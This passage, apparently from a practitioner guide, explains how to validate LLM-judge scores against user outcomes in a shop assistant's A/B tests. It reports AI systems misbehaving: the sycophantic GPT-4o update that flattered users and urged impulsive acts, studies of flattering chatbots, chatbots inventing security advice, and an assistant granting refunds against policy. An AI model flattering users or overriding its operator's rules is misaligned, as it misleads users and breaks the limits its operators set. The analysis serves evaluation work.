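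The judge could agree perfectly with the experts in both cases. If the next change had a judge effect of +4, record A would suggest an outcome effect of about +0.3 points, and record B would suggest about +0.06. The record B estimate is close to the average outcome effect of all six changes, so the judge's score would have added nothing to it.

Trial-level surrogacy is how well changes' effects on judge scores predict their effects on user outcomes, across many comparable changes. It is strong in record A and absent in record B, although six changes are far too few to measure it well.

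### The medical origin of the idea

The term comes from medicine, where researchers look for early measures that can replace slow ones such as survival. *Informed decision-making*, a review of the statistical methods, traces the formal theory to the statistician Ross Prentice. His main criterion was that the early measure should account for all of the treatment's effect on the final outcome. Persson and colleagues adapted this criterion for language models.

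Prentice's criterion concerns patients within a trial. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) explains why researchers also need to compare results across many trials. Its main example is breast cancer treated with drugs before surgery. In some patients, no tumour is found in the tissue removed at surgery, a result called a pathological complete response. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with this response had a relapse or another serious event at 0.44 times the rate of those without it.

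Across the same 12 trials, the drugs' effects on complete responses barely predicted their effects on relapses (R² = 0.03, 95% confidence interval 0 to 0.25). *Standardizing pCR/MPR Assessment in NSCLC After Neoadjuvant Therapy*, a review of lung-cancer research, describes the same pattern.

Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why this can happen, and each has a counterpart at the shop:

- A treatment can affect survival by another route, for instance through lethal side effects. A new version of the assistant might write better replies but take ten seconds longer to send them.
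- Patients with milder disease do better on both measures, whatever the drug. Customers with easy requests get better replies and also write back less often.
- Doctors may treat patients more aggressively after a poor response, which helps those patients catch up. If the shop's staff phoned every customer whose reply the judge failed, a worse version of the assistant would trigger more calls, and its resolution rate might hardly suffer.

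Buyse and colleagues think the last reason is probably the most important. It can remove the link across trials even when the early measure does drive the outcome.

Other early measures do predict the later outcome. For one type of early breast cancer, treatment's effect on survival without a recurrence predicted its effect on overall survival with an R² of 0.85 (interval 0.67 to 1.00), after the researchers excluded one outlying trial. Using the earlier measure might halve the time to a result, because about 20% of patients had a recurrence or died within six years, while deaths alone took 13 years to reach 20%.

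Schultzberg proves that neither kind of surrogacy implies the other. A measure can track the outcome within every test and still fail across tests. For example, two changes might each make the assistant's replies two points more thorough on the judge's scale. In the first test, customers have complicated requests and need the detail, so each extra point raises resolution by half a point. In the second, customers have simple requests and give up reading, so each extra point lowers resolution by half a point. Thoroughness fully explains the change in resolution in both tests. But the same judge effect of +2 comes with an outcome effect of +1 in the first test and −1 in the second, so it doesn't help predict the outcome effect in the next test.

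A judge can also predict the effects of changes well while predicting individual outcomes poorly. Suppose each change raises the average judge score by exactly as much as it raises the average resolution rate, but individual customers' scores and outcomes vary for unrelated reasons, such as patience. The judge effect would then predict the outcome effect perfectly across tests, even though a customer's judge score within one test would be a poor predictor of whether her request was resolved.

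### How noise hides a real link

The shop can only estimate the effects of its past changes from samples of replies and customers. Random error in these estimates makes the link between judge scores and outcomes look weaker than it is.

Schultzberg illustrates this with an invented set of 200 past changes to a support assistant, with all effects in percentage points:

| | Judge effect | Outcome effect |
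|---|---|---|
| Average true effect | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Variance of the true effects | 4 | 0.09 |
| Sampling variance of each estimate | 1 | 0.09 |
| Variance of the estimates | 5 | 0.18 |
| Reliability | 4/5 = 0.8 | 0.09/0.18 = 0.5 |

Reliability is the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between changes. Half of the variation in the measured outcome effects is therefore noise. If the true R² is 0.6, the R² that the team calculates from its estimates will on average be close to

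0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. A team that saw 0.24 might give up on a judge that was actually useful.

The shop's problem could easily be worse. Reducing the error in the outcome effect to 0.3 points (the square root of 0.09) takes about 53,000 customers in each arm when 60% of requests are resolved. The shop planned its earlier test with 9,600 per arm, which gives an error of about 0.7 points. If its changes had true effects as small as those in Schultzberg's example, the reliability of its outcome effects would be only 0.15, and a true R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.07.

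More past changes don't remove the shrinkage. They only make the team more certain of the wrong number. But every experiment reports a standard error, so the team knows roughly how much noise to expect and can subtract it. The correction has three steps:

1. Calculate the variance of the measured judge effects, the variance of the measured outcome effects, and the covariance between them. In the example, these are about 5, 0.18 and 0.465.
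2. Subtract the average sampling variance from each variance. This leaves 5 − 1 = 4 and 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09. The covariance stays the same, provided that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated.
3. Recalculate R² as the covariance squared, divided by the product of the two corrected variances: 0.465² / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6.

The corrected R² is nearly right on average, but it can be far off for any single record. Schultzberg simulated 1,000 records of 200 changes each, with a true R² of 0.5 and equal noise and signal variance in both measures. The uncorrected R² averaged about 0.13, while the corrected R² averaged 0.53, with a typical error of 0.17 in either direction. When the noise variance was twice the signal variance, the typical error grew to 0.28, which is too large to distinguish a strong link from a modest one.

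If the judge's Youden's J is the same for every change, its mistakes shrink all the judge effects by the same factor and leave R² unaffected. If J varies from one change to another, for instance because the shop replaced the judge model halfway through, the measured R² falls. With an average J of 0.7 that typically varies by 0.2, a true R² of 0.6 would fall to about 0.55 even before sampling noise. The shop can avoid much of this by storing the replies from every past test and regrading them all with its current judge. Regrading doesn't help when the judge makes different mistakes on the old and new versions, and those differences can reverse the sign of a judge effect.

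### The rule for shipping, dropping or testing

With the corrected averages, variances and covariance, the team can calculate what a new judge effect implies. Schultzberg assumes that the true effects follow a bivariate normal distribution, so the effects on each measure have a bell-shaped spread and a straight line describes the link between them.

Let x be the measured judge effect of the new change. The expected outcome effect is

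m(x) = average outcome effect + [covariance / (variance of judge effects + sampling variance of x)] × (x − average judge effect)

In the example, the slope in square brackets is 0.465 / (4 + 1) = 0.093, so

m(x) = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

Some uncertainty about the outcome remains, with a variance of

v = variance of outcome effects − covariance² / (variance of judge effects + sampling variance of x)

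That is 0.09 − 0.216/5 = 0.0468, and its square root is 0.216 points. The probability that the change fails to help is the area at or below zero under a normal curve with mean m(x) and standard deviation 0.216.

| Measured judge effect | Expected outcome effect | Chance that the change does not help | Decision at 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +0.38 | 4% | Ship |
| +2 | +0.19 | 19% | Test |
| 0 | 0.00 | 49% | Test |
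| −2 | −0.18 | 80% | Test |
| −4 | −0.37 | 96% | Drop |

On a normal curve, 10% of the area lies more than 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. The chance of failure therefore reaches 10% when m(x) is 1.28 × 0.216 = 0.277 points. Solving for x gives a judge effect of +2.94 points, and the team ships a change if its judge effect is above that. The same calculation with −0.277 gives −3.02 points, and the team drops a change if its judge effect is below that.

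The team would ship about 14% of changes and drop about 6% without an experiment, and A/B test the other 80%. About 5% of the changes shipped without a test would fail to help. This is lower than 10% because most of them score some way above the +2.94 threshold, where the risk is smaller. If the team kept rewriting each prompt until it just passed, most of these changes would score close to the threshold and the failure rate would approach 10%.

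How many experiments the rule saves depends on the strength of the link. These are Schultzberg's figures for a 10% risk:

| True R² | Judge effect needed to ship | Shipped | Dropped | Still tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +4.84 points | 2.6% | 0.4% | 97.0% |
| 0.6 | +2.94 points | 13.7% | 5.8% | 80.5% |
| 0.9 | +1.85 points | 27.3% | 16.0% | 56.7% |

Grading more replies also helps, but it can't strengthen a weak link between the true effects. Halving the error in the judge effect from 1 point to 0.5 takes four times as many replies and lowers the threshold from +2.94 to +2.36.

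Schultzberg's example generously assumes a judge that is almost as informative as an A/B test. The measured judge effect accounts for 48% of the variation in true outcome effects, while a typical A/B test result accounts for only 50% because the tests are so noisy. Even with this judge, the rule settles only a fifth of the decisions.

The 10% limit also covers only one outcome. Without an A/B test, the shop would lose the guardrail metrics that could show harm to other outcomes, such as higher refund costs.

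### How often the rule misses its target

So far, the calculation treats the averages, variances and covariance as known. In practice, a team has to estimate them, and if its record happens to make the link look stronger than it is, the team will set the shipping threshold too low.

Schultzberg measured this in simulations with a true R² of 0.6. He used a stricter target, allowing no more than 5% of shipped changes to fail to help. For each record size, he drew 1,000 records, calculated a threshold from each, and worked out the failure rate that threshold would produce.

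| Past changes in the record | Average failure rate among shipped changes | Records whose threshold exceeds the 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.3% | 20% |
| 200 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 400 | 2.7% | 6% |

The averages are reassuring, but each team has only one record of past changes and can't tell whether it is one of the unlucky teams. With 100 changes on record, a fifth of teams would run more risk than they intended. In the worst case, 16.8% of shipped changes failed to help, more than three times the target.

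A team can allow a margin for error by, for example, calculating the threshold for a 3% risk when it can tolerate 5%. More good changes would then go to an A/B test, but that usually does less harm than setting the threshold too low and exposing every customer to a bad change.

### A real record on which nothing ships

Schultzberg also applied the whole procedure to real experiments from the Upworthy archive of headline tests. He treated the headline that readers saw most often as the old version and the next most viewed as the new one. After removing tests with too few views and tests from a period of faulty randomisation, he was left with 183 changes.

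GPT-4o-mini rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100. Its prompt was to judge how clearly the headline conveyed what the reader would get, without holding back the point to force a click. The outcome was the share of readers who clicked.

The estimates of the judge effects and outcome effects were both fairly precise, with reliabilities of 0.93 and 0.74, so noise would have lowered the true R² by only about a third. After correction for noise, R² was 0.023. The upper end of a rough 95% interval would be only about 0.10, so the weak result is unlikely to come from having too few headlines.

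At 10% risk, the calculated shipping threshold was a judge effect of 134 points. The largest possible effect on the scale is 100, so no headline could qualify, and all 183 changes would go to an A/B test. The rule should work this way when the judge's score is uninformative. The team doesn't save the time it hoped to, but it also doesn't ship changes based on that score.

The Upworthy analysis shows that a precise judge can still predict a particular outcome poorly. This judge rated how informative headlines were, but the experiment measured clicks, and an informative headline that gives away the point may leave readers with no need to click. The result doesn't show that judges in general are unreliable. A judge asked to predict clicks might have done better, as might one that rated support replies in a record of resolved requests.

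It also leaves the most important part of the rule untested on real data. Schultzberg had set aside half of each test's readers to check whether the shipped changes really helped, but nothing shipped, so he never used them. The evidence that the rule keeps harmful changes within the limit comes entirely from mathematics and simulations.

### Comparable changes and false relationships

Schultzberg thinks the strongest assumption is that the past changes and the next one come from the same population, with the same link between judge scores and outcomes. A company's past changes usually include revised prompts, new search methods and new models, and pooling these groups can create a relationship that doesn't exist within any of them.

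Suppose the shop has tried two kinds of model change. Switching to a cheaper model lowers both the judge's score and the resolution rate by 3 points on average, and switching to a newer one raises both by 3 points on average. Within each group, the effects of individual changes have a variance of 1 on each measure, and a change's effect on the judge's score is unrelated to its effect on the resolution rate.

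R² is therefore zero for the cheaper models and zero for the newer ones. When the shop puts the groups together in equal numbers, the gap between their averages adds 9 to each variance and 9 to the covariance:

pooled R² = 9² / [(1 + 9) × (1 + 9)] = 0.81

The judge's scores distinguish expensive models from cheap ones, which the shop can already do from their prices. The scores don't help the shop choose between two newer models, even though its analysis would show a strong link.

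Schultzberg also simulated a less extreme mixture of prompt revisions, with an R² of 0.72, and model swaps, with an R² of 0.02. The pooled R² was 0.27, which is too low for the revisions and too high for the swaps. When he applied the pooled threshold to model swaps, 9.8% of them shipped without a test, and 10.6% of those failed to help, against a target of 5%. A threshold based on model swaps alone would have been 13.5 points, and every swap would have gone to a test.

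Nubank's record of its card agent could have a similar problem, because it mixes versions that gained new tools with versions that had revised instructions.

Defining narrower groups before looking at the results could help, but it leaves fewer changes in each group. The 183 Upworthy changes fell into ten groups according to which feature the new headline added or removed. Each group had between 9 and 27 changes, and the highest R² was 0.15. Schultzberg found that the results in every group were consistent with no link at all.

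Grouping changes under a sensible label also doesn't guarantee that they are comparable. Dooskin grouped 279 web page tests by type of change and tried to predict each result from how often that type had won elsewhere. The predictions were no better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015. The same kind of redesign won on some sites and lost on others.

Medicine also shows that the link between a substitute measure and the real outcome can weaken over time. In advanced bowel cancer, a drug's effect on how long the disease stayed under control once predicted its effect on survival almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, the R² was 0.46. Buyse and colleagues connect the fall to the growing number of treatments available to patients after their disease progressed. At the shop, the link might weaken in the same way if a new help page started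 resolving the requests that the assistant got wrong.

The shop can calculate the slope between judge and outcome effects for each group and test whether the slopes differ. It can also estimate the relationship from older changes and use it to predict the outcome effects of later ones. If the predictions are sound, a line fitted to actual effects plotted against predicted effects should have an intercept of zero and a slope of one. With 20 changes in a group, though, either check could easily miss a large difference.

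### Normal distributions, shared errors and incomplete records

Schultzberg tested several other assumptions by breaking them one at a time. The table shows the results with 200 past changes and a 10% target.

| What differs from the assumptions | True R² | Average estimated R² | Shipped changes that fail to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5.2% |
| Very large effects are more common | 0.60 | 0.61 | 6.0% |
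| Judge effects are skewed to one side | 0.60 | 0.62 | 4.2% |
| Reported standard errors are 20% too small | 0.60 | 0.34 | 2.2% |
| Errors in the two measures have a correlation of 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 9.6% |
| Errors in the two measures have a correlation of 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 11.6% |
| One change in five belongs to a hidden group with a weak link | 0.33 | 0.34 | 26.2% |

Assuming that effects follow a normal distribution is mainly a convenience. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026), which studies how to combine quick measures with slow ones, calls this a standard assumption that makes the mathematics tractable. Experiments at several large technology companies have produced extreme effects more often than a normal distribution predicts. This matters little here if the effects still form a single population, because the failure rate in the simulation rose only from 5.2% to 6.0%.

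A hidden group does much more damage. The estimated R² was almost exactly right for the mixture as a whole, yet more than a quarter of shipped changes failed to help. The average link between judge scores and user outcomes doesn't apply to the hidden group, but high judge scores from that group are just as likely to cross the threshold. Checks on labelled groups would miss the problem if nobody knew the group existed, so a team using the rule would still have to A/B test a random sample of the changes it ships.

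A straight line may also fit poorly. Customers might not notice a small improvement in the replies, and once nearly all replies are good, further gains may not resolve any more requests. A rule based on changes from the middle of the range would then overestimate the benefit at either end.

When the judge's scores and the outcomes come from the same customers, the errors in the two estimates are correlated. The correction then counts chance variation shared by both estimates as a real relationship. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, a judge with a true R² of 0.6 looks nearly perfect. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, 2024) warns that when true effects are weak, the covariance between estimated effects can be highly biased even with many experiments.

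Standard errors that are too small cause a safer failure. The team subtracts too little noise, so it underestimates the link and ships 4% of changes instead of 15%.

The remaining assumption is that the record includes every change the team tried. Most records don't, because teams often run an A/B test only if the new version has already scored well with the judge. Schultzberg shows that the correction can then make the link look perfect, although one might expect the narrower range of judge effects to make it look weaker.

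In his example, the true effects have a variance of 1 on each measure, the sampling variances are 0.5, and the true R² is 0.6. The team tested only changes with above-average judge effects. Excluding the lower half reduces the variance of the measured judge effects from 1.5 to about 0.55. Subtracting 0.5 for noise then leaves about 0.05, far less than the real variation among the changes the team tested. Dividing by 0.05 gives an R² of about 2.4, which is impossible. The usual correction moves the estimates to the nearest possible values, which makes R² exactly 1.

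A team in this position would believe that its judge was flawless, so an R² at or near 1 should make a team suspicious. If the team knows the old cut-off, it can fit a model that allows for the missing changes, but there may be no rule to correct for if people decided case by case which versions to test.

Schultzberg himself calls the assumptions strong and hard to verify in his account for Spotify's engineering blog.

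### What a team can do with ten past experiments

A team with ten past experiments can't use the rule safely. In Schultzberg's main example, the expected correlation between measured effects is about 0.49. With ten experiments, a 95% confidence interval around that value would run from −0.20 to 0.86, so the team couldn't tell whether higher judge scores go with better or worse outcomes.

Counting how often the judge and the A/B test favour the same version doesn't solve the problem. If the tests are as noisy as in the example, even a judge that always picked the truly better version would match the measured result only about 75% of the time. In ten tests, that judge would match six or fewer results 22% of the time, while a judge that picked at random would match seven or more 17% of the time.

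Ten experiments can still be enough to show that a big effect on the judge's score doesn't ensure a big effect on outcomes. For example, three changes might each raise the judge's score by more than five points, while large A/B tests show that none of them moved resolution by more than a few tenths of a point. The shop could then read the conversations to find out why.

The team can also use the judge to choose which new prompts to test first. The team should occasionally include a safe but low-scoring prompt, or its record will contain only changes that the judge scored highly.

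Meanwhile, it can build a record that would support the rule later. For each change, the shop should save:

- the replies from both versions, so that it can regrade them with a newer judge
- the judge effect and the outcome effect, each with its standard error and from separate customers
- the type of change, written down before anyone sees the results
- the reason for running the test, including whether the judge's score influenced the decision
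- every result, including those from changes that failed

A company that runs hundreds of similar experiments a year could have enough comparable changes within months. At two tests a month, the shop would need more than four years to collect 100, and by then its assistant would probably run on a different model.

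## When user outcomes should overrule the judge

Suppose the shop's judge gives a new version of the assistant higher scores, but the new version resolves fewer requests in an A/B test. If the test was sound, the shop should trust it over the judge on whether the change helped customers get their requests resolved. The shop should not use the test to decide whether the replies were accurate or safe, because customers often can't tell.

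tianpan.co's *When Your Evals Disagree*, a practitioner's guide, describes a messier conflict. A week after a prompt change, the judge's score is up 8%, human graders see no difference, sales are down 2% and the thumbs-up rate is flat. Everyone in the meeting can cite a number for the decision they already wanted. The guide's advice is to write down beforehand which measure prevails under which conditions, and to give one named person the authority to apply the rule.

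### The case for putting outcomes first

The shop runs its support service to solve customers' problems, and it uses a judge because waiting to see whether those problems were solved is slow. Spotify Engineering calls judge scores proxies, valid only while they track the outcome the company cares about. If a sound A/B test shows that a change raised the score but hurt the outcome, the score failed as a proxy in that case.

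Because an A/B test assigns customers at random, it also estimates the effect of a change even if the judge is bad. Judge scores can replace the test only if they capture everything about the change that affects customers, a condition called surrogacy. More data can't make this condition hold. Spotify points out that even an infinite number of model predictions would reveal only the change's effect on the model, whereas adding customers to an A/B test brings the estimate closer to the effect on customers.

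Customers also react to things that no criterion mentions. When Nubank tested an agent that explains its products, satisfaction rose but the self-service rate fell slightly. Gupta and colleagues attribute the fall to temporary failures of requests to the language model. A judge that grades finished replies would have nothing to grade when a request failed, and it would also miss problems such as a confusing button.

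These are good reasons to treat user outcomes as the ground truth about a change's effect. But an A/B test only estimates the change's average effect on the outcomes the team measured, for the users and period it covered. It doesn't grade individual replies. If the resolution rate falls by one percentage point among 20,000 customers, about 200 fewer have their requests resolved, but the judge could still be right about every reply. For instance, the new version may have correctly refused 200 refunds that the old one would have granted.

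### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One objection is that users may reward a product for behaviour that is bad for them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, after users in an A/B test liked it. The company withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which score answers so that training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The update changed memory, brought in newer data and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The updated model validated users'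 doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which used measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, reports that users were also more likely to return to this version daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

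Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too eager to praise users and keep them talking. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these warnings against favourable numbers, and it chose to rely on the numbers.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

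The A/B test probably measured users' approval correctly. But OpenAI had just trained the model partly on approval, so higher approval was to be expected and was weak evidence that the model had become more useful. A team that trains on a signal needs to measure a different outcome to tell whether the training worked.

The testers' judgement was the best evidence OpenAI had before the launch. The offline scores looked good, as did the user data, so the case doesn't show that offline scores are safer. Nor do the complaints show that the average user disliked the update, because they came from the most vocal users.

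OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to evaluate sycophancy before launch, give hands-on testing more weight and add an optional early-access phase. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

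Returning to an earlier version did not fully solve the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI restored a version from March that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. An A/B test compares a new version with the current one, so it can't reveal a fault that both share. A model could also become more flattering through a series of small changes that each pass the test.

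By August, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy directly. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the main GPT-5 model a sycophancy score of 0.052 on stored prompts, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The A/B results are more persuasive because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training reward, which would tend to improve the score on stored prompts. Both measures cover only the replies, not what happened to users.

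But some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Whether people prefer flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the endorsing model rated themselves 25% more in the right, 10% less willing to make amends, and 13% more likely to use the model again. Across the experiments, people rated flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. A company that chose between these models by user ratings would pick the one that made people less willing to make amends.

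However, these experiments compared flattery with disapproval, which few people enjoy. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral option. In the study, 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, then chose one to keep talking to. The flattering one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third under an even split. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one more often praised its objectivity.

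*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found a limit to this preference. The study gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Its ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's first inclination than one that didn't. The gap grew to 59 points in a version prompted to be more flattering, and people found this version less useful and less enjoyable.

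*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* also contains one of the best arguments for measuring outcomes. A language model graded the transcripts and found the ordinary chatbot sycophantic. Yet the chatbot brought the decisions of people with opposite inclinations closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push such people further apart. A team that judged the chatbot only by its transcripts might have rejected it even though it helped users.

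The results fit together if people like some agreement but not unlimited praise. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), trust and perceived competence rose as replies went from critical to neutral or mildly affirming, then fell when they became flattering. Agreement is also sometimes correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred answers in three collections of human preferences were only somewhat more validating on average, often where agreement was appropriate.

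Users therefore won't always approve of flattery, but a team can't count on them to mark it down. The shop could have its judge grade flattery in both arms of every test, as a guardrail alongside the satisfaction survey.

### Errors that users never discover

Suppose the assistant tells a customer that her blender's two-year warranty lasts only six months. She thanks it and buys a new blender elsewhere. The shop records a resolved request and perhaps a good rating. If a new version of the assistant makes this mistake more often, its resolution rate may even rise.

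People are poor at noticing such errors unless something reveals the right answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which participants who received no feedback on their answers found an assistant that had always been wrong as persuasive as one that had always been right. With feedback, participants learned which assistants to trust. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more, or were more familiar with them, were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot first gave them a wrong one.

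*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of chatbots that give computer-security advice, shows which errors people catch. Participants lost some trust when the chatbot sent them to the wrong place in a menu, because they could see the mistake at once. But when a chatbot that was meant to be reliable invented security advice, the participants who received it followed it without question. The researchers discovered the problem only when they read the logs afterwards.

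Renewed contact is a good check on tracking links at the shop, because a customer will write back if a link doesn't work. But she won't write back about a warranty right she has never heard of. Experts who can look up the answer should keep the final say on errors like that, and the shop should not accept more false statements in exchange for a higher resolution rate.

### Harms that are rare, late or counted elsewhere

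Some harms are too rare for an ordinary A/B test to detect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting a 10% rise in that rate would take about 2.3 million users in each arm. OpenAI would also have to measure the rate, but it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress when it tested the GPT-4o update on a small share of users.

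Approval ratings can make matters worse by counting such harm as a success. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They found that 0.076% carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a belief in a secret plot. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than average. Most users who had clearly acted on a false belief still held it. Sharma and colleagues report that the classifier came within one level of the human rating over 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so the classifier's accuracy is uncertain.

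Stored examples are far more efficient than live traffic for checking how the assistant handles rare dangers. Suppose one customer in 1,000 reports an appliance that is smoking or giving shocks. Experts could grade the assistant's replies to 500 such requests in about 17 hours. If none were unsafe, the true rate of unsafe replies to such requests would probably be below 0.6%. With 300 such requests a week, that would mean fewer than two unsafe replies a week, provided the stored requests resemble the live ones.

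Other harms take time to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal problems with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks. Compared with people who had the neutral chatbot, those with the flattering one consistently found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. Yet they were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. The difference is small, but a test based on ratings after each conversation would have missed it and favored the flattering chatbot.

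A company can look for late effects by keeping a random group of customers on the old version for months. If the shop kept 15,000 customers on the old version and 40% of customers normally buy again within six months, it could measure the new version's effect on repeat purchases to within about 0.8 points. The shop could then detect a large drop in repeat purchases but not a slight one.

A measure can also improve because it stops counting hard cases, as when a company moves them from its assistant to staff. Suppose the assistant satisfies 90% of 800 customers with easy requests and 40% of 200 with hard ones, or 80% overall. If the company sends all the hard requests to staff, the assistant's score rises to 90%. But if the extra work makes the queue longer and staff satisfy only 35% of those customers, the share of all customers who are satisfied falls to 79%. Counting every customer assigned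 to an arm, whether the assistant or staff answered them, avoids this problem.

These problems don't justify trusting the judge's score over user outcomes to tell whether customers benefited. They can be addressed with better outcome measures, guardrails, longer tests, and expert checks on accuracy and safety. Expert grades have limits too, because a refusal can be correct under the shop's refund policy and still drive customers away. The shop may then want to change the policy, but it should do so openly rather than let the assistant break the rules.

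### Reading the two results together

| | Outcome improves | Outcome gets worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge score rises** | Release if the guardrails hold and experts find no new errors. | Hold the release. If the checks find no fault with the test or the outcome, keep the old version. |
| **Judge score falls** | Hold the release until experts have checked accuracy and safety. If they find no problem, follow the outcome and correct the judge. | Drop the change. |

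When the results conflict, the shop should work through five checks in this order:

| Check | Judge up, outcome down | Judge down, outcome up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the experiment sound and large enough? | Chance or lost records may have created the loss. | Chance or lost records may have created the gain. |
| 2. Does the judge err more on one arm? | It may favour the new version's style, such as longer replies. | It may penalise the new style, such as shorter replies. |
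| 3. Do experts side with the judge? | If not, follow the outcome and fix the judge. | If they find false or unsafe replies, don't release. |
| 4. Is the criterion irrelevant to users? | The replies may be better in a way that customers don't notice. | The judge may penalise something that customers value. |
| 5. Is the outcome a poor measure of benefit? | It may count correct refusals as failures. | It may reward flattery or improper refunds. |

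The outcome comes last because a disappointed team can always find fault with it. For the first check, according to tianpan.co, an A/B test can overrule the judge if it has enough users, covers the people the change affects, uses a measure chosen in advance and runs long enough for that measure to respond.

Analysing only the requests that a change affects can greatly reduce the number of customers a test needs. If a change raises resolution by four points for 5% of requests, the gain across all requests is only 0.2 points, and detecting it would take 960,000 customers per arm. If the shop analyses only the affected requests, it needs 2,400 of them per arm, which requires about 48,000 customers per arm.

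The guide also allows a team to set aside a negative A/B test if human graders see an improvement and the team can attribute the loss to a known disturbance, such as the season. This exception is mostly a mistake. The season affects both arms equally, so it can't explain a difference between them. The team would need evidence that the disturbance affected one arm more than the other.

When the judge's score rises but resolution looks flat, what the shop can conclude depends on the width of the interval for the change in resolution. If the interval runs from −2 to +2 points, the shop has learned very little. If it runs from −0.2 to +0.2, any effect on resolution is tiny, and the judge is rewarding something that barely affects it.

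*When LLM-as-Judge Metrics and User Preferences Diverge*, a practitioner's account, describes a system that users preferred over 70% of the time, although an automated measure rated only 55% of its answers correct. The measure counted any fact that wasn't in the reference answer as an error. When the team switched to a measure that accepted extra information consistent with the reference, the score rose to 78%.

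The team was right to investigate, but the two original figures did not contradict each other. Users can prefer a system that is right 55% of the time if the alternative is worse. An added fact can also be consistent with the reference and still be false, and users may have liked the longer answers without checking them. The team should have had experts check a sample of the added facts before adopting the new measure.

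### A conflict worked through

Suppose the shop gives its assistant access to order records so that it stops granting refunds after the 30-day limit. In an A/B test with 40,000 customers per arm, the judge effect is +1.5 points (interval 0.5 to 2.5), but the resolution rate falls from 60.0% to 58.8%, a loss of 1.2 points (interval 0.5 to 1.9).

The number of customers in each arm matches the planned split, no records are missing, and chance is unlikely to explain the loss. Before the test, the shop had named the group it expected the change to affect most, the 3% of customers who ask for a refund too late. Experts grade 200 replies to such customers from each arm without knowing which version wrote them. They pass 20% of the old version's replies and 90% of the new one's. In a sample of other replies, they see no clear difference. The experts therefore agree with the judge.

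The late requests also account for the whole loss. Their resolution rate fell by 40 points, and 3% of 40 is 1.2. Among all other customers, resolution did not change, give or take 0.7 points, which is within the one-point margin that the shop had set in advance. The refund log explains the fall:

| Late refund requests | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved by an improper refund | 80% | 10% |
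| Resolved within policy | 10% | 40% |
| Not resolved | 10% | 50% |

The criterion matters to the shop even though these customers would rather have the money. The outcome is a poor measure because it counts every improper refund as a success. If the shop counts only resolutions within policy, the new version is ahead by 0.9 points overall, with an interval from 0.2 to 1.6. But the shop chose that measure after seeing the results, so it should use it to explain the loss, not to claim that the new version is better.

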